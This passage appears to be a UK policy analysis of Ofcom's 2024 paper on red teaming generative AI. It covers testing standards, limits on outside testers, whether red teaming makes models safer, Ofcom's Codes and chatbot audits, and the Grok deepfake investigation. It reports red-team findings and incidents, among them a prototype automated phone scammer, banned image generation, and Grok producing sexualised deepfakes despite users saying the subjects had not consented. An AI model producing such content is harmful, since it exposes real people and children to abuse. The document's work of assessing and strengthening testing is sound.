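Amendment 209 would have put its testing duty in a new section 46D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The Act as passed adds only sections 46A to 46C, so the duty did not become law in that form, although ministers got a separate power over AI chatbots. A compulsory test would still have to wait for the regulations, because without them the law would require firms to risk committing a crime.

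### Standards and outside testers

Ofcom also lists the lack of a testing standard as one of three outside barriers. By 2024 the international standards body ISO had published standards on quality and risk management for AI in general, but the industry had no agreed standard for red teaming. The US standards agency NIST was due to publish red-teaming guidelines that summer, but Ofcom didn't know how detailed they would be or whether industry would support them. Google DeepMind had proposed its own method, STAR, but few others had adopted it.

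Some developers told Ofcom that they didn't want a strict standard so early, because it could lock everyone into one approach. That is a fair objection to a standard that dictates the attacks, but a weaker one to a standard for reporting. Firms could choose their own prompts but still have to publish how many they used, the mix of techniques, the success rate for each technique and the classifier's error rate. With those figures, readers could have seen that the comparison between Models A and B was misleading.

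Limited access makes red teaming harder for outsiders. In 2024, developers seemed to do most red teaming themselves or hire testers for it. Journalists and charities mostly ran small exercises with few prompts, or tested only open models for a narrow range of harms. Ofcom says this is because some developers forbid outside red teaming, so researchers who try it can lose their accounts or face legal action. Some firms run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues, whose work Ofcom cites, found cases of "favouritism towards researchers aligned with the company's values".

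The planned testing defence would protect an authorised charity from prosecution, but section 111 doesn't require a company to give the charity access to its model, and it doesn't stop the company from closing the charity's account.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) looks at outside testing more broadly, covering the obstacles to a trusted market for independent checks on AI and ways to support one. But Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone.

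The remaining outside barrier is that safeguards added after a red-team exercise may not work, and people can remove them from open models.

### Does red teaming make models safer?

Ofcom ends its paper with six questions for researchers and industry:

1. Are there more examples of red-team results that led firms to add safeguards, which were then proven to make a model safer?
2. Will it become possible to red team audio, video and multi-modal models robustly?
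3. What is reasonable to expect of smaller services, and how many already use red teaming?
4. What are the latest tools for automating the work, and what is coming next?
5. What would help services find out whether people are using their model to generate CSAM, if they can't test for it directly?
6. How much resource does each stage usually take, and is Ofcom's estimate realistic?

Large developers have since answered much of the question about automation. The government's response on CSAM is to legalise direct testing, which would help testers find out what a model can do but wouldn't show how people are using it.

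The question about proven safeguards is the most important. The word "more" implies that Ofcom already had some examples, but the paper describes no case in which a firm found a flaw, added a safeguard and then showed that the model was safer. In the nearest example, OpenAI and Google reportedly strengthened their chatbots' safeguards in 2023, but when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the chatbots five months later, they produced false narratives at the same rate as before.

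There is good evidence that red teaming finds flaws. Microsoft's team built a working prototype of an automated phone scammer, and Snap's testers got its image generator to produce scenes that the company had banned. Red teaming is much harder to use as assurance that a model is safe, because a team that finds nothing may have missed flaws.

Ofcom quotes the view of the advocacy group Data and Society that red teaming is most effective when nobody disputes that the testers have found a flaw. Ofcom uses this to support its advice to define the harm clearly, but the same point also suggests that red teaming will work less well where people disagree. Many of the harms that Ofcom regulates are hard to judge. It is easy to check whether a model has given out a working credit card number, but often hard to decide whether a post about dieting promotes an eating disorder.

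Ofcom says that red teaming will miss some vulnerabilities and tells firms to use other methods as well, so it can reply that it never offered red teaming as proof of safety. That is a good defence of the paper, but it doesn't show that red teaming reduces harm.

Some of the best later evidence comes from OpenAI, which trains its models on attacks its automated red teamer discovers. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted hidden instructions much better than an earlier model. Red teaming probably explains some of the improvement, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the tests didn't cover the kind of content Ofcom worries about.

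A better test would compare two copies of the same model, one with the safeguards that came out of a red-team exercise and one without. A new team that hadn't seen the original prompts would attack both. The firm would also need to check that the copy with safeguards still answered harmless questions.

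## What became of the paper in Ofcom's work on generative AI?

In the 2024 paper, Ofcom wrote that it "may in future consider" recommending red teaming in its Codes of Practice or other formal guidance. It has come closest in draft guidance from February 2025 on protecting women and girls, where it suggested red teaming as one way to test a service's features. Red teaming isn't among the Code measures that Ofcom has singled out as useful against GenAI risks, and Ofcom's 2026 strategy for AI doesn't mention the paper. But Ofcom has started testing chatbots itself, with methods much like those in the paper.

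### The Codes

The first Codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025, one for user-to-user services and one for search services. *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, an explanatory memorandum on later changes, describes core measures for all kinds of illegal content and extra ones for particular harms such as CSAM, terrorism and fraud.

Shortly before it finished those Codes, Ofcom explained how the Act applies to GenAI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter gives five examples of draft Code measures that would help protect users. A service should make a named person accountable for compliance, take down illegal posts quickly, employ enough trained moderators, check ages where it allows the most harmful content, and make complaints easy.

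None of the five involves testing a model before release, even though Ofcom had published the red-teaming paper less than four months earlier. They mostly help once a chatbot has produced something harmful and somebody has shared or reported it. A service could do all five without red-teaming its chatbot before launch, although it would separately have to assess the risks.

Ofcom announced more additions to the Codes on 16 November 2026, mainly about detection. Its *Statement* on additional safety measures recommends that certain services use technology that can recognise child abuse images nobody has identified before. It also recommends that more services use hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and that services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

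Some of this is clearly relevant to GenAI. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so hash matching alone will miss it. But these measures deal with existing images and the people who make them, not with testing whether a model will produce such images. For CSAM, that testing is still mostly illegal. The new measures still have to go through Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on detection technology for a broader range of harms.

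Detection has done much better than red teaming, and a likely reason is that it is easier to supervise. Ofcom can check whether a service has installed hash matching. To enforce a red-teaming measure, it would have to judge whether the exercise was any good, and in 2024 it found no agreed standard for doing that. Ofcom says that it regulates outcomes and doesn't tell firms which technologies to use, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it recommends hash matching by name.

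### Guidance on women and girls

Ofcom proposed in its consultation document *A safer life online for women and girls* that services carry out "abusability evaluations and product testing", with red teaming as an example. According to the law firm Wiggin, these evaluations "test how easy it is to abuse a tool or feature for harm". Ofcom also suggested using personas and working with experts who understand how perpetrators behave, as it had in the red-teaming paper.

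Red teaming has a broader meaning in the guidance than in the 2024 paper. A red team looks for ways that malicious people could use any feature of a service, not just a GenAI model. For example, a dating app could red team its location sharing by working out how a stalker would exploit it. But the guidance is narrower in that it concentrates on people who intend harm, while the paper also covers ordinary use.

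When Ofcom published the final guidance in November 2025, it said it expected firms to put new services and features through abusability testing before rolling them out. But the guidance is voluntary, as the technology law society SCL explains in *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*.

In *Open letter to industry*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, promised a report in May 2027 on how firms have applied the guidance. The prospect of criticism in the report may persuade some large companies to do the testing. If Ofcom also asks how they tested and what it cost, the report could answer some of the questions Ofcom left open in 2024.

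Ofcom said in the paper that it expected to add evidence about GenAI to its Register of Risks, which services can use to understand how different harms arise. It has since done so. In *New priority offences*, a 2026 statement on serious self-harm and cyberflashing, Ofcom added research on AI chatbots to the register's chapter on suicide and self-harm. The research gives red teams better material for their scenarios, but adding it to the register doesn't require services to set up a red team.

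### The other discussion papers

Ofcom's discussion papers on deepfakes have had a more visible effect on policy than its red-teaming paper. *Deepfake Defences*, the red-teaming paper's companion, lists a dozen ways to tackle harmful deepfakes, from filtering a model's outputs to ranking deepfake sites lower in search results. According to Wiggin, Ofcom concluded that firms will probably need a combination of them.

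In *The Attribution Toolkit* (2025), Ofcom examined four ways to tell users how content was made: watermarks, metadata about its origin, AI labels and notes that add context. The trade publication IBC reported that 85% of UK adults in Ofcom's research supported AI labels on online platforms, but only 34% had ever seen one.

*The Era of Answer Engines* (November 2025) is about AI search, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries above ordinary search results. Ofcom's page for the paper lists safeguards among its topics, from changes by platforms to teaching users media literacy. The newest paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, followed in November 2026, after Ofcom announced plans to study AI companions and the unhealthy dependence they might encourage.

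In its AI strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) says the deepfake research "directly informed" its draft Code on fraudulent advertising. The research helped Ofcom assess ways to prevent deepfake adverts. In the strategy, Ofcom also discusses *The Attribution Toolkit* and *The Era of Answer Engines*, but does not mention red teaming or the 2024 paper.

The paper may still have had some influence, since Ofcom chose only a few case studies for the strategy. But the two papers, published on the same day, fared very differently. The deepfake work was probably easier to use in policy because Ofcom was already preparing a Code on fraudulent adverts and needed to compare the options. Ofcom also ran its own experiment on how well common watermarks survive attempts to remove them, whereas its evidence on red teaming was mostly second-hand.

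Under the strategy, Ofcom intends to keep working with companies that check other firms' AI systems, and it sees possible opportunities to support audits against specific regulatory requirements. Auditors could use red teaming, but Ofcom hasn't committed to any method.

### Ofcom's own chatbot tests

Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of the social media platform X and its chatbot, Grok, on 17 February 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, researchers were to carry it out in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed.

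Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, describes a broader study of services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snap's My AI and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Researchers pose as fictional users, some aged 13 to 17 and others adults. They enter prompts and record the responses to find out whether and how each chatbot generates harmful content for different kinds of user.

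This is close to red teaming as Ofcom defined it in 2024, although Ofcom doesn't call it that. The adversarial part may be missing, because the researchers follow a structured protocol and Ofcom doesn't say whether they can change tactics partway through or try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. If they ask only innocent questions, they will learn much more about what a child might see by accident than about what a determined teenager could get.

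One advantage of a fixed protocol is that Ofcom can compare the results, as it could with a benchmark, if the researchers put the same prompts to each chatbot. Ofcom expected to finish the research by the end of 2026 and to publish its findings shortly afterwards. The findings could give Ofcom first-hand evidence, which the 2024 paper lacked, of how often well-known chatbots fail and how much work it takes to find out.

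### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom wrote its November 2024 letter after several disturbing incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also created bots that imitated real people, including two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

The Online Safety Act doesn't have a category for chatbots. Whether it covers one depends on what the chatbot can do, as Ofcom explains in the letter and in a later guide for the public, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025):

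| What the service offers | How the Act treats it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Users can share the chatbot's output, or chatbots they have made, with other users | User-to-user service | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, from content harmful to them |
| The chatbot searches more than one website or database | Search service | The same kinds of duty, for search |
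| The chatbot can generate pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography service | Use highly effective age checks |
| None of these | Not regulated | None |

The platform that hosted chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey would count as a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act if other users could talk to those chatbots. A service that offers group chats with a chatbot also counts. The Act doesn't cover a companion app that only talks privately to one person, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography, even if its advice is harmful.

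A second gap is that the Act may cover a service without covering everything its chatbot produces. In an update on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the duties on illegal content and on protecting children apply to AI output only if users share it with each other or encounter it through search. A private answer that meets neither condition can still fall under the separate rules on age checks if it is pornographic.

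The fictional case that Ofcom used to show how red teaming could protect children includes a risk that Ofcom may have no power to make the service address. The service is a large social media site, so the Act certainly covers it. But if a child privately asks its new chatbot for extreme dieting tips and the chatbot answers without searching the web, the children's safety duties don't seem to cover the answer under Ofcom's 2026 explanation, because nobody has shared it and it isn't pornographic. The duties would apply if the child posted the answer for others to see.

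Ofcom was careful to refer to "in-scope" GenAI features in the paper, and it addressed its advice to other firms as well as the services it regulates. That was sensible, because a company that only builds models may be in the best position to fix a flaw, even when Ofcom has no power over it. But a Code that included red teaming wouldn't have applied to many of the firms the paper was written for.

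### Grok and the new power over AI services

The scope problem drew much more attention in January 2026, when people used the Grok account on X to create and share sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

The AI company xAI also provides Grok as a standalone service. Ofcom could investigate how X had handled images on its social network, but it said that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. Ofcom instead considered whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

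SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) notes that Ofcom is looking at whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, a question particularly relevant to red teaming. A short red-team exercise would probably have revealed that Grok could produce sexualised images, because ordinary users produced them at great scale.

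Testers would have to be careful, because since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. But this harm is easier to test for than CSAM, because a team could use photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. The team could also tell the chatbot that the person in the picture objected, to see whether that changed its response.

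According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters reported that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. A firm should want its own testers to find this sort of result before a news agency reports it.

Ofcom said that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. Later in February the government announced that it would bring more chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to do this through regulations. In its June strategy, Ofcom was still preparing for those regulations and offering to help the government make them workable.

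Such regulations would make the 2024 paper relevant to more firms. A company with a private, one-to-one chatbot would have to assess whether the chatbot could produce illegal content, and red teaming is an obvious way to do that. But duties limited to illegal content wouldn't close the gap in Ofcom's fictional case, because content that promotes eating disorders is generally legal and comes under the separate children's duties. Ofcom was also preparing for possible new powers under another recent law, on schools and children's wellbeing.

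The investigation into X was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X under certain conditions, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom decided to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom stopped assessing X's compliance with its duties to protect children for the time being, without deciding whether X had broken them.

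Ofcom had not reported a provisional finding against X by then, and it promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The decision could matter for red teaming even without a new Code, because the Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. If Ofcom decided that X's assessment fell short because nobody had properly tested Grok, other services would have a strong reason to test their own chatbots.
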